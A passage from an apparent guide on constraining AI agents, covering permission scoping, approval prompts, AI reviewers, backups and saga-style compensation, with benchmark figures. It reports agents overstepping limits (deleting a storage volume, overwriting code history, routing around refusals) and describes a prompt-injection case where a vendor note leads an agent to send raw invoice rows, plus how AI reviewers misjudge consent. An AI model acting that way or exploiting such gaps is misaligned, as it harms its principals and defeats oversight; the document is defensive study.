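| GPT-4o, AgentDojo | 45.63% | 5.09% | 3.1 points |
| GPT-5.4, AgentDojo | 33.23% | 0% | 7.2 points |
| GPT-4o, InjecAgent | 23.24% | 8.63% | 11.7 points |
| GPT-5.4, InjecAgent | 11.95% | 0% | 5.9 points |

Each figure comes from a single run. The losses on AgentDojo's 97 tasks without an attack were three and seven tasks, so another run might give different numbers. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao wrote the AgentDojo policies after reading the descriptions of the users' tasks. A shop owner can't read next month's requests, so her rules would probably block more legitimate work.

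Researchers disagree about how much Progent reduces the number of tasks agents complete. Shi and colleagues report that agents completed about as many tasks with it as without it. When Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested it without attacks, agents completed 68.04% of tasks with Progent and 78.35% with AgentCap. They found that Progent's rules often blocked legitimate calls whose arguments the model hadn't predicted. *Bounded Agents* (2026) found little difference between Progent and its own system in banking and office tasks under attack. Both comparisons come from researchers with competing systems, so principals should measure the reduction on their own tasks.

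Some attacks are hard to stop by limiting permissions because they resemble the user's request. In one test of the system in *Bounded Agents*, 18 attacks succeeded, and in 14 of them the attacker wanted the same type of action as the user. If the user asks for a payment, a rule that allows payments won't stop a payment to someone else unless it also fixes the recipient. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes a related safeguard for coding agents that sets a task's maximum permissions before the agent reads any of the repository's text.

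These benchmarks measure protection against attackers, not against the agent's own mistakes. A token that lets the agent delete only one named table doesn't help if the agent has chosen the wrong table, so the shop still needs deletion protection.

### Permissions based on what a tool can undo

*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes agent software from Amazon that limits each tool according to what it can do to the outside world. Each tool must come with a list of the kinds of effect it can have, such as writing files or contacting websites. L3M's developers have rated how far the software can undo each kind, and a tool gets the rating of its least reversible effect, much as in Waghmare and Sufi's classification.

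A tool's maker can declare its actions harder to undo than their effects imply, but not easier. L3M will not start if any tool's declaration breaks this rule. This prevents the mislabelling that the Model Context Protocol's hints permit. If L3M's developers misrated a kind of effect, however, the mistake would affect every tool that uses it.

By default, a tool runs without review if L3M can undo its effects or if a token has limited its reach in advance. Editing a file meets the first condition because the software saves the old contents first. The second condition lets an agent send code to a repository named in its token, even though nobody can recall the code afterwards. L3M labels both kinds of tool "tame", which can mislead, because a "tame" action could remove a column from the live database if the repository feeds a pipeline like the online shop's.

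Eisenach and colleagues tested how much these limits hinder an agent on 37 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. Every configuration used Claude Opus 5 and had three attempts at each task. The shell in the table is a tool that runs almost any typed command. L3M normally sends these commands for review.

| Configuration | Tasks solved at least once in three attempts |
|---|---|
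| Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with permission checks off | 59.5% |
| L3M with a shell and no review | 41.7% |
| L3M with only tame tools | 27.0% |
| L3M with only tame tools and no programs written by the agent | 24.3% |

Comparing the two middle rows is the best way to judge the permission limits, because L3M is new and its developers haven't tuned it as Anthropic has tuned Claude Code. Without the shell, L3M solved about two thirds as many tasks, the figure that Eisenach and colleagues emphasise. But its successful attempts fell by nearly half, from 34 to 18, so it also became less reliable. When the agent could write its own programs, which can't exceed its existing permissions, it solved only one more task.

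In a separate comparison, reviewing every shell call left the success rate about the same but required roughly 85% more model calls. None of these experiments tested whether L3M prevents damage. Eisenach and colleagues instead rely on mathematical proofs about individual checks, and acknowledge they haven't proved that the checks are secure in combination.

### Whether narrow permissions make an agent useless

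People want agents to handle work that nobody planned in detail, and narrow permissions seem to prevent that. Measurements partly support this objection, but the losses vary by system. L3M lost about a third of its solved tasks without a shell. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) found that an earlier system, IsolateGPT, reduced task success by up to 34%, while the paper's own system, SEAgent, completed about as many tasks as an unprotected agent. AgentCap's losses ranged from about 3 to 12 points.

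The loss seems to depend on how closely the limits fit the work. In the Progent tests, Shi and colleagues also tried a simpler defence that removed whole tools before the agent started. It completed fewer tasks than Progent and stopped fewer attacks, because it could only block a tool entirely or allow every use of it. This suggests that the mug shop would do better to let the agent change stock counts but not prices than to take away its access to the product database.

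The L3M result also probably overstates what a principal has to give up. Terminal-Bench tasks run in a disposable container, where a shell can do little lasting harm. The mug shop could let its agent run any command on an isolated staging system with invented customers, and enforce the narrow limits only where a change would reach the live shop. The agent would keep most of its freedom to find and test a solution.

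None of these tests measured the hours that people spend waiting for a reviewer or a token with broader permissions. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* notes that the field has no agreed way to evaluate least privilege, and proposes measuring wrongly refused calls, delays and the burden on users as well as attacks prevented. The shop can collect some of these figures by logging every refused call for the first month. The owner and developer can then see which refusals blocked real work and widen the relevant permissions from accounts the agent can't use.

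## Deciding which actions need a person's approval

An agent with narrow permissions can still take some dangerous actions. The Lisbon agent has to buy a ticket, and the mug shop may want its agent to sign up for services. The agent should wait for a person's approval before some of these actions. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) describes where to set the threshold for asking as an open question, but a principal can start with a short calculation.

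### When a prompt is worth its cost

An agent should ask before an action when:

$$p \times d \times L > c$$

Here p is the chance that the action is a mistake, d is the share of mistakes a reviewer catches, L is the loss the principal can't recover, and c is the burden of asking. The left side is the average loss a prompt prevents.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that p is 1%, d is 60% and c is $0.50, which pays for 30 seconds of a reviewer's time at $60 an hour. If signing the transcription contract is a mistake and nobody notices until day 20, the principal loses $260. A prompt prevents 0.01 × 0.6 × $260 = $1.56 of loss on average, which is more than it costs, so the agent should ask before signing. If the agent is buying a $20 month of cloud computing with no refund, a prompt prevents only $0.12 of loss on average and isn't worth the interruption. With these numbers, a prompt is worth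 its cost when the possible loss is more than about $83.

L often differs from the purchase price. For the wholesaler's $200,000 order, L is the $4,000 return fee if the company can afford to wait for the refund. The share of mistakes a reviewer catches also depends on what the reviewer can see. A manager will probably notice a flight on the wrong day, but she can't catch an exit fee that the prompt leaves out.

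The rule fails when an agent repeats a mistake. If the agent misreads one instruction and places 50 orders of $20, each order is too small to justify a prompt, but the total loss is $1,000. One prompt for the whole batch would prevent $6 of loss on average. The principal should apply the rule to a running total as well as to each order.

### Catastrophic and unknown losses

Suppose an action has a one-in-a-million chance of wiping out a shop's records, which would cost $200,000. Under the rule, a prompt is worth $0.12, the same as for the cloud computing. But the shop could survive many $20 losses, while a single $200,000 loss would close it. The average loss is a poor guide when the principal couldn't survive the loss itself. The shop also can't know that the chance is one in a million. Even 100 deletions without a mistake would show only that the chance is probably below 3%.

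Nobody can put a figure on L for other actions, such as signing a contract that no person has read or sending an email that might reveal a customer's address.

These actions need a fixed rule that applies however reliable the agent seems. UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, a university lecture on agent software, sorts effects into tiers much like the classes R0 to R4. An agent may read files and edit its own copy of the code without asking. A person must approve the exact action before the agent sends an email, publishes a grade or deploys code. Deleting data requires approval from two people or an emergency procedure with extra checks. If nobody answers a request, the agent must stop rather than treat silence as approval.

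### How prompts wear reviewers out

Reviewers may catch far fewer than 60% of mistakes. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers did coding work with the company's agent. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

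The table shows how much this matters, keeping p at 1% and c at $0.50.

| Share of mistakes caught | Smallest loss that justifies a prompt |
|---|---|
| 60%, the invented figure | $83 |
| 17%, early in a session | $294 |
| 5%, after 50 or more prompts | $1,000 |

Unnecessary prompts therefore make the necessary ones less useful. But a low d, the share of mistakes the reviewer catches, doesn't make an action safe to run without asking. Suppose an action has a 1% chance of a mistake that would cost $900, and the reviewer catches 5% of mistakes. A prompt prevents $0.45 of loss on average and costs $0.50, so it isn't worth showing. Without it, though, the action still loses $9 on average. The principal should remove the permission, cap the loss, or cut other prompts until reviewers start paying attention again.

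Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Its earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. A perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless, so these figures don't prove that people are careless. An experiment in which every tester saw a command known to be dangerous gives better evidence of whether they are. But the testers weren't protecting their own code, and Anthropic published the result while replacing the prompts with an AI reviewer.

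Reviewers did much better in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, by Yan (2026), in which 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the task, and participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of those that did. But they had nothing else to do, and more than a third of the requests should have been blocked. Reviewers have far less reason to stay alert when an agent errs once in 100 actions, so 60% is probably optimistic for everyday use.

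Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they clicked through familiar approval prompts and sometimes skipped review under time pressure. Others turn the prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports the agent's actions ran with automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt didn't make clear how the command would affect the user's files.

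Anthropic's study of agent autonomy found that new Claude Code users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users with 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic takes this as a sign that they have moved from approving actions to monitoring them, and it argues against requiring approval for every action. Monitoring works well for a long series of edits, but it would not have saved PocketOS's storage volume, which was deleted in nine seconds.

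The same study supports reserving approval prompts for irreversible actions. If only the 0.8% of tool calls that appeared irreversible needed approval, a person would see fewer than one prompt per 100 calls. However, software would have to recognise those calls reliably. About 73% of calls appeared to have a person involved in some way, but this is an upper bound because Claude sometimes mistakenly identified human involvement.

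No AI company appears to have published how often users confirm or reject shopping agents' purchases. The closest figures come from Yan's simulated day. Of the 34 people who had to approve each action separately, 12 accepted $12 travel insurance they hadn't asked for, and 11 accepted a $25 airport lounge pass. They caught about two thirds of the unwanted purchases, though they weren't spending their own money.

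### When AI writes more code than people can review

Code review is the form of approval with the best long-term data. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests (proposed code changes) per engineer.

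Among the 564 developers with at least three active months, the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month by April 2026, 2.09 times the figure for early 2025. The company had 3.1 times as many pull requests but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the average load per reviewer doubled.

People kept up by reviewing less. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Over the same period, the share that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%.

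He and colleagues describe the merge and revert rates as stable, though the merge rate fell from 91% to 85% and the share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly. The missing human review may still have made a difference. The merge rate measures reviewers' decisions, so it is a poor measure of quality once reviewers have become more lenient. The revert rate excludes faults that nobody has noticed or that developers fixed in another way.

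He and colleagues claim only to have found no sudden drop in quality. Their measures don't cover outages or how hard the code is to maintain. They also didn't separate changes that a company can reverse from those it can't, so their results don't show that the online shop could safely remove a database column without approval.

Other companies' figures are mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that, across 224 organisations, people reviewed AI-assisted pull requests less often than other pull requests, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the figures by contributor.

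Some teams seem to choose which agent changes to leave unreviewed. Among projects that merge changes without review, *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found a no-review rate of 69% for agents' changes to tests but 25% for their bug fixes. This roughly matches the approval rule, since a bad test usually does less harm than a bad fix.

### What the approval has to specify

A manager who approves "book the Lisbon flight" has agreed to a goal, which her agent could meet with a $400 ticket or a $900 one. UT Austin's lecture recommends approving one exact action instead. For the flight, its five steps would work like this:

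1. **Prepare.** The agent writes down the flight, the passenger, the airline, the $400 price and the fare rules, but doesn't buy anything.
2. **Validate.** Ordinary code checks that the flight exists, that no details are missing and that the agent's mandate allows the purchase.
3. **Approve.** The manager sees these details and agrees. The software stores a hash of them with her identity, a one-time number and an expiry time, which is 15 minutes in the lecture's example.
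4. **Verify unchanged.** Just before paying, the software fetches the fare again and compares it with what she approved.
5. **Execute.** The software pays, marks the approval as used and saves a receipt with the booking reference.

If the fare rises to $460 while the manager is reading the prompt, the fourth step stops the purchase and the agent has to ask again. Without that step, the agent would pay $460 when the manager had approved only $400.

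Changes in data are easier to miss. Suppose a developer approves the removal of a database column because it is empty, and 20 minutes later a colleague starts storing customers' gate codes in it. The command hasn't changed, so its hash still matches, but running it would now delete the codes. The approval therefore has to include the condition that the column is empty. The database should check this and remove the column in one locked step, so that nobody can add a gate code in between.

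Security researchers call this kind of flaw "time of check to time of use". *Mind the Gap* (2025) looked for it in 66 realistic multi-step agent tasks and found a possible case in 56. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that the earlier paper's combined defences reduced the rate of such flaws in agents' runs from 12% to 8%.

A change outside the action itself may also invalidate an approval. In an example from *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026), a user approves an invoice payment and someone then blocks the vendor. The amount and recipient are the same, but the approval no longer holds. *Loop Engineering* (2026) applies the same principle to coding agents. Approval of one version of a plan doesn't cover the next, and permission to act in a test environment doesn't cover production.

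An approval's conditions should cover only the facts that would change the reviewer's mind, such as the price, the recipient or whether the column is empty. If the approval lapsed whenever anything in the mug shop's database changed, every new order would cancel it.

### Approving each action or the whole plan

Requiring approval for each action gives a person a last chance to stop it. Besides fatigue, the main weakness is that harm can build up over several steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look fine, and the approval prompt doesn't show where the file's contents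 came from.

Hossain and colleagues tested four kinds of prompt on 80 volunteers. Half of the requests broke the user's instructions.

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
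| The same facts, with their combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The study was small and exploratory, and the difference in harmful approvals between the two most detailed prompts could be due to chance. People took 17 seconds longer per request with the prompt that stated the consequence than with the short description, which adds about $0.28 at $60 an hour, but they caught 76% of harmful requests instead of 45%. If 1% of requests are harmful, the extra time is worth its cost when approving a harmful request would cost more than about $90.

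Such a prompt for the design program might read "This commits you to $1,200 over 12 months, with no early exit", while a conventional one might mention only the first $100. *Let the Agent Do It?* also suggests that prompts show how fully the user could recover from the action.

Approving a plan takes fewer prompts than approving each step and lets the reviewer see how the steps fit together. Yocco's *Designing For Agentic AI* describes an agent that responds to a cancelled flight with a plan to process the refund, book a later flight, notify the hotel and email the new itinerary. The traveller can accept the plan, edit it or take over. People seem to engage more with plans, since Claude Code users reject 39% of them but only 3% of permission prompts. Users probably reject some plans because they prefer another approach, not because they caught a mistake.

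A plan can go out of date before the agent finishes it. If a traveller has approved a plan that includes a later flight and that flight is full, the agent must either ask again or improvise. If it improvises, the traveller has in effect approved only a goal, not the steps for reaching it. The traveller could approve the plan as a whole and still confirm the exact fare before the agent pays.

### Budgets and standing rules

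An agent with a budget approved in advance can act without prompts until it reaches a limit. Yocco's example is an agent that disputes charges under $50 by itself and reports afterwards. A budget suits frequent, similar actions where the possible loss is small and known. But nobody checks whether each purchase makes sense, so the principal must be willing to lose the whole budget.

Yan had some participants set standing rules before the simulated day, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. The rules were meant to protect them, but these participants blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than those who reviewed each action.

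This was mostly because people put off the decision by choosing "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. They then approved 66.8% of the overreach that reached them, compared with 40.3% among participants who had set no rules and saw every action. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead, 133 had a person's approval. The study can't explain why participants with rules approved a larger share. They may have felt that their rules already protected them. Yan also assigned some of them to the rules without randomisation, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

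None of the rules had a spending limit, so the result provides little evidence about budgets. It suggests that a principal gains little from a standing rule that only produces another prompt. The 16 "never" rules blocked 31 overreach actions without a prompt.

### A second AI model as the reviewer

Since August 2026, Claude Code has used an AI reviewer by default on several paid plans, and in October Anthropic announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. The reviewer is a second model that reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed tool calls. It doesn't see the agent's explanations, which might lead it to a bad decision, or the results of earlier calls, which might contain a prompt injection. A quick check errs towards blocking, and a slower check reconsiders any calls the first one flags. In Anthropic's tests on 10,000 real tool calls from its employees, the two checks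 together wrongly blocked 0.4%.

An AI reviewer is cheap enough to run on every risky call. In the experiment with 1,053 testers, it blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, and its performance didn't decline in longer sessions. It also interrupts people much less. Cursor reports that a similar reviewer in its coding tool blocks about 4% of the actions it examines, and that about 7% of chats are interrupted at least once.

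Part of the case against relying on the reviewer comes from Anthropic's own tests, in which it missed 17% of 52 real cases where an agent had gone too far while trying to help. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, it treated a request to "clean up" a pull request as permission to overwrite the code's history. The reviewer was therefore weakest at judging consent, which an approval is supposed to establish.

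A second model may also overlook the same problems as the agent, particularly if both come from the same company. And it can't make up for inattentive people if it passes difficult decisions back to them. In a third version of Yan's simulated day, an AI reviewer correctly referred all seven overreach actions to the participants, who then approved 46% of them.

Agents are designed to look for another way to finish a task, so they may keep trying after a refusal. Claude Code hands control back to a person after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session. The principal should make sure the agent can't use another tool to take an action the reviewer has refused.

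Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production. The mug shop could follow that advice and use the other methods for everything else, as in this example, which uses the invented values from the start of the section.

| Action | Loss the shop can't recover | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Changing a stock count after saving the old one | Almost none | AI reviewer only |
| Buying packaging for up to $50 an order | Up to $50 each time | Budget of $200 a month |
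| Signing the transcription contract | $260 by day 20 | The owner approves the exact terms and total cost |
| Emailing a customer | Unknown | The owner approves the exact text and recipient |
| Deleting the table of old orders | Possibly catastrophic | Two-person release |

No single packaging order reaches the $83 line, but the monthly budget does, so the owner should approve the $200 afresh each month.

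## Preparing recovery before the agent acts

Reviewers miss some mistakes, so a principal also needs a way to recover from an action that everyone approved, and it has to arrange most of this in advance. Once the online shop's pipeline has removed the column of delivery notes, the shop can't restore them from the live database. It may also discover that the only developer who can open the backups is away.

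An agent is a poor choice to repair its own mistake. Vanlightly argues that the confusion that caused the damage also spoils the repair, as happened with Gemini CLI and a folder that didn't exist. He suggests recovery mechanisms that don't depend on the agent, such as read-only backups and a log that records each operation before it runs. A person can then work from the log even if the agent's account of events is wrong.

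### Saving the earlier state

A snapshot is a copy of a file, database or disk at one moment. Many storage systems can make one in seconds, so software can take one just before each risky call. The call has to wait until the snapshot is complete. In tests by Waghmare and Sufi, the software withheld the agent's edit every time it couldn't save the old file. The snapshot also has to cover everything the call changes. For example, a copy of an online shop's database won't restore product photos stored in a separate folder.

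Snapshots are good for quickly reversing a recent mistake, but they are often stored on the same storage as the original, as PocketOS's backups were, so one deletion can destroy both. The principal therefore needs another copy elsewhere.

Soft deletion hides data and keeps it for a while before destroying it. A principal can build this into the agent's tools. When the agent asks to delete a file, the tool moves it to a folder outside the agent's reach, and a person can move it back. In a database, the tool can mark a row as deleted, but then every program has to skip the marked rows, or a sales report, for example, will count cancelled orders. Soft deletion is also not enough when a customer has a legal right to have their data erased, so the business needs to set a date for destroying the hidden copy.

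The backup system that holds the last copy should have its own account. It can log in to the shop's database with a read-only credential and copy the data out, so that no credential at the shop can alter the backups. A live duplicate of the database can't replace these backups, because it copies any deletion within seconds.

The less often the shop makes backups, the more recent data it can lose. If it makes one at 2 a.m. and the agent destroys the database at 2 p.m., the backup is missing twelve hours of orders. The shop should also keep some backups for longer than a mistake could go unnoticed. Suppose the pipeline removes the delivery notes on the 5th, and the shop finds out when the month-end report fails on the 31st. If it keeps backups for 14 days, then on the 19th it deleted the last one that had the notes. Old orders are read only by the accountant, each January, so the shop should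 keep some backups of them for more than a year.

### When restoring a copy erases later work

Even a perfect copy doesn't include what people did after it was made. Waghmare and Sufi tested three ways of undoing an agent's edit to a text file, including cases where someone else edited the file after the agent.

| What happened after the agent's edit | Put the whole old file back | Restore only if the file is unchanged since | Three-way merge |
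|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Restored | Restored | Restored |
| Someone edited another paragraph | Erased the later edit | Left the file for a person | Removed the agent's edit and kept the later one |
| Someone edited the same line | Erased the later edit | Left the file for a person | Left the file for a person |

A three-way merge compares the saved original, the agent's version and the current file, then undoes only the agent's changes. Each cell in the table covers four files, and eight files in total contained later work. Restoring the saved original erased that work in all eight. The merge kept it in all eight but finished the repair in only four, because software can't tell which of two edits to the same line to keep.

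The principal can undo a change to a single value with a conditional reversal. Suppose the mug shop saves its $12 price before its agent changes it to $1.20. The reversal restores the $12 price only if the current price is still $1.20, so it changes nothing if the owner has already corrected the price to $11. This worked in the tests on SQLite, a small database program, including when someone had edited another row in the meantime. The database's own rollback command could not undo the changes, because the agent's tool had made each one final before it returned. As described earlier, deleting the agent's table erased someone else's entry. A check for new rows prevented this and left the decision to a person.

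Waghmare and Sufi also tested Git, the program most software teams use to track versions of their code. After an ordinary commit, or saved version, the standard undo restored everything they measured. They also had the agent commit in the middle of a merge, when Git is combining two lines of work. The same undo then restored the files but lost the markers that record a merge in progress. A developer who carried on from there could save the result as an ordinary change, and Git would have no record that the two lines had joined.

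In another Git test, a colleague committed after the agent did. The undo moves the branch back one commit, so it removed the colleague's commit and left the agent's in place, though the colleague's file stayed on disk. Checking before the undo that the agent's commit was still the newest prevented this.

Waghmare and Sufi also closed browser tabs that contained half-written drafts, then reopened them with each browser's function for restoring a closed tab.

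| How the page kept the draft | Chromium and Firefox | Safari |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text box, nothing saved | Full draft | Nothing |
| Saved for the current session | Full draft | Nothing |
| Saved on the computer after every change | Full draft | Full draft |
| Saved on the computer after the first edit only | Full draft | First edit only |
| Formatted-text editor, nothing saved | Nothing | Nothing |

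Opening the page's address afresh recovered less, because only drafts that the page had saved on the computer came back, and only up to the last save. So before an agent closes a form, it should save the draft through the website or copy the text elsewhere. The Safari results may partly reflect the test method, because the tests ran Safari through its ordinary windows and the other two browsers through automation software.

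All these tests used a few small, invented files and databases on local machines. The eight file results come from two situations, each repeated with slightly different text formats, and most of the Git and database results come from two examples each. No test included edits made during a restoration, which would cause the most trouble in a busy workplace. The tests show that these undo methods can fail, but not how often.

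### Delaying an action or limiting who it affects

An email can't be unsent once a customer has read it, so the mug shop needs a chance to stop it before it goes out. The shop could hold its agent's emails in an outbox for 15 minutes so the owner can delete any she doesn't want sent. She won't be watching all day, so software should also hold the whole batch if the agent queues more than, say, 20 emails in an hour. That rule would have stopped the 3,000 false "your parcel is delayed" messages from the staging system. The agent must not be able to skip the queue. Login codes can't wait 15 minutes, but they can go out by another route, with text the agent can't edit.

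Gradual release limits how many people a bad change reaches. Suppose the online shop takes 2,000 orders a day and a new checkout page fails for one customer in 50. If 1% of customers get the new page on the first day, about 20 of them will try to order, and the chance that the page fails for at least one is about 33%. With 10% of customers, or about 200 orders, the chance is 98%. Starting at 1% keeps the damage small, but a day without complaints is weak evidence that the page works. The shop should try 10% before it gives everyone the new page, and have software switch customers back to the old one when checkouts start to fail.

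Gradual release protects only what is kept separate for each group of customers. All the shop's customers share one database, so if the version released to the first 1% removes the delivery notes, they are gone for the other 99% as well.

### Changing a live database in two stages

Reverting the shop's code restores the column for delivery notes but not the notes themselves, because the repository doesn't contain customer data. To recover them, the developer has to restore a backup to a separate database and copy each note to the order with the same number. This doesn't change newer orders, but it is slow, requires care, and only works if the backup still has the notes.

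The shop can avoid most of this by adding first and removing later. Suppose its agent is replacing the column of notes with two new ones, for the gate code and for a safe place to leave the parcel. The first change adds the new columns, fills them from the old one, and has the checkout save every new note in both places. Programs that still read the old column keep working, and if something goes wrong, the shop can return to the old code without losing a note. If the checkout wrote only to the new columns, the old code would find no notes for recent orders.

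The second change removes the old column, and the shop should make it weeks later, after at least one month-end report has run without that column. If the agent is removing a column without replacing it, the first change can rename the column instead. The month-end report still fails, but the developer can fix it by changing the name back, and all the old notes are still there.

The two changes need separate approvals. The online shop's pipeline promotes anything that runs for ten minutes without errors, so if both changes went through automatically, it could remove the old column that same afternoon. The method also requires the developer to keep two sets of notes consistent for a month and remember to make the second change. That change is still just as hard to reverse, so the shop should save the column first.

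### A trip in which the car fails

When nobody can restore the earlier state, the principal has to rely on compensating actions, such as cancelling a booking. In the 1980s, database researchers worked out how to organise these actions for a job with many steps. A long job could hold on to parts of a database and keep shorter jobs waiting. In *SAGAS*, Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987) proposed splitting it into a saga, a sequence of smaller transactions that each take effect as soon as they finish. The database guarantees that either every transaction finishes or compensating transactions make up for the ones that finished.

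If each step T has a compensating step C, and step j fails, the saga runs like this:

$$T_1,\ T_2,\ \dots,\ T_{j-1},\ (T_j \text{ fails}),\ C_{j-1},\ \dots,\ C_2,\ C_1$$

Suppose the manager's agent is booking a trip to Lisbon again, and this time she also wants a car. The flight and hotel have the same terms as before, and she can't reuse the fare.

| Step | What the agent does | Result |
|---|---|---|
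| T₁ | Books the flight | Pays $400 |
| T₂ | Reserves the hotel | Pays nothing yet |
| T₃ | Tries to book a car | Fails, because none are left |
| C₂ | Cancels the hotel | Free until Monday evening, then $180 |
| C₁ | Cancels the flight | The airline keeps the $400 |

The saga has worked as designed, but the manager has still lost $400, or $580 if the agent tried to book the car on Tuesday, because compensation can recover only what the terms of each booking allow.

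The agent would do better to book the car first, then the hotel, and buy the flight last. If no car is available, the manager loses no money, because the agent hasn't bought anything else. If the flight sells out, the agent can cancel the car and the hotel, provided both are free to cancel. The manager takes the risk that the fare rises while the agent is reserving the car.

Sagas compensate in reverse order because later steps may depend on earlier ones. For example, a hotel might give a lower rate to passengers on a certain flight and charge more if the flight is cancelled before the room. When the bookings are independent, deadlines matter more than order. If the agent had reserved the hotel before buying the flight, strict reverse order would make it cancel the flight first. At five o'clock on Monday, a slow airline website could then delay the hotel cancellation past its deadline and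 cost the manager $180.

She may not want to cancel anything, since taxis for two days could cost her $80, much less than the $400 fare. An agent that treats the trip as all or nothing would cancel the flight because it couldn't get a car, so the manager should mark the car as optional before the agent starts.

It can also be hard to tell whether a step has failed. If the car company's website stops responding, it may have taken the booking without sending a confirmation. Sookocheff uses a similar trip in *fault tolerance and data consistency using distributed sagas* and asks whether a user who tries again will book every part of it twice. The agent should look up the booking before it either retries or cancels. Cancellations can fail too. In a single database, one program can keep trying until the compensation goes through. Nobody does this across an airline, a hotel and a car company, so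 a named person needs an alert while there is still time to phone the hotel.

### Sagas and undo in agent software

*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies sagas to groups of AI agents. Its main example is a trip from San Francisco to Berlin and Cologne with five bookings, each paired with a cancellation, though the airline and the hotel still set the cancellation fees. The software records which bookings depend on which, so it can cancel and replan only the affected part of the trip. It also keeps a permanent log of completed actions outside the language model's context.

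The log matters because a model's new plan can contradict what has already happened. In one test, friends were sharing lifts to a wedding when an accident tripled travel times around the airport at 1 p.m. DeepSeek R1 made a new plan in which a driver set off for the airport just after 1 p.m., although he had already arrived there at 12:40. An AI travel agent with the same fault might cancel a hotel booking it had never made, or book a second hotel.

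Chang and Geng report that only SagaLLM handled the accident correctly. But they also describe the schedule from OpenAI's o1 as workable though less precise, so the difference is smaller than the first claim suggests. They ran four planning problems in March 2025 and describe individual schedules without giving success rates. None of the tests made or cancelled a real booking, so they provide evidence about planning and memory but not about getting money back.

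When Kang and colleagues tested POLAR, they also tested a simplified saga-style system that they wrote themselves. In the simulated airline tasks, it raised the four weaker models' average scores by 0.03 to 0.11 points and lowered the scores of the two strongest. In the retail tasks, it lowered the scores of five of the six models. As with POLAR, these scores don't show whether the system prevented any harm.

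STRATUS, which Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, describe, uses agents to repair faults in cloud systems. It records the state of the system, runs up to 20 commands and then checks whether the fault has got worse:

$$\mu = w_1 A + w_2 V + w_3 L$$

A is the number of alerts, V the number of broken service commitments and L the number of unhealthy machines, and the weights set how much each counts. If μ is no higher than before, STRATUS keeps the changes. Otherwise it undoes them, starting with the latest, and tries something else. In one example, a bad repair raises μ from 15 to 30, and undoing it returns μ to 15. STRATUS blocks any action that can't be undone, or replaces it with one that can. For instance, it moves a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it.

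Using the model GPT-4o, STRATUS solved nine of 13 repair problems in AIOpsLab, a benchmark of simulated cloud failures, while the best competing agent solved six. When Chen and colleagues allowed only one attempt per problem, STRATUS solved two. When they allowed more attempts but removed its ability to undo changes, it solved three. The test was small but the difference was large, which suggests that retrying helps little if each attempt starts from the state the last failed attempt left behind. STRATUS was slower and more expensive than the best competitor, taking about 14 minutes and costing $0.88 per problem, compared with four minutes and $0.21.

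It also solved half of the 18 problems in a second benchmark, ITBench, but this is weaker evidence. In eight problems, restarting the broken parts was enough because the simulated fault didn't survive a restart. Chen and colleagues warn that restarting may not fix real faults, such as a wrong setting.

STRATUS guarantees that a failed repair leaves the system no worse than before, but only if one agent at a time makes changes and every undo is exact. In an online shop, a customer who places an order during a repair breaks the first condition. The guarantee also covers only the state after the undo, so customers would still have encountered the errors while μ was 30. Nor does μ measure lost data. Removing the delivery notes triggered no alerts and broke no machines, so the formula would have allowed it, and only the rule against actions with no undo could have stopped it.

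Most of the evidence for undoing agents' actions comes from code repositories and test systems, according to the review *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (November 2026).

### Agents that repeat a payment

Restoring the agent itself can cause new damage. Many agent programs save checkpoints, which are copies of the agent's progress, so that the agent can resume after a crash. Suppose the Lisbon agent pays $400 for the flight and crashes before it saves the confirmation. The software restores it to a checkpoint from before the payment. The agent has no record of paying, so it buys the ticket again.

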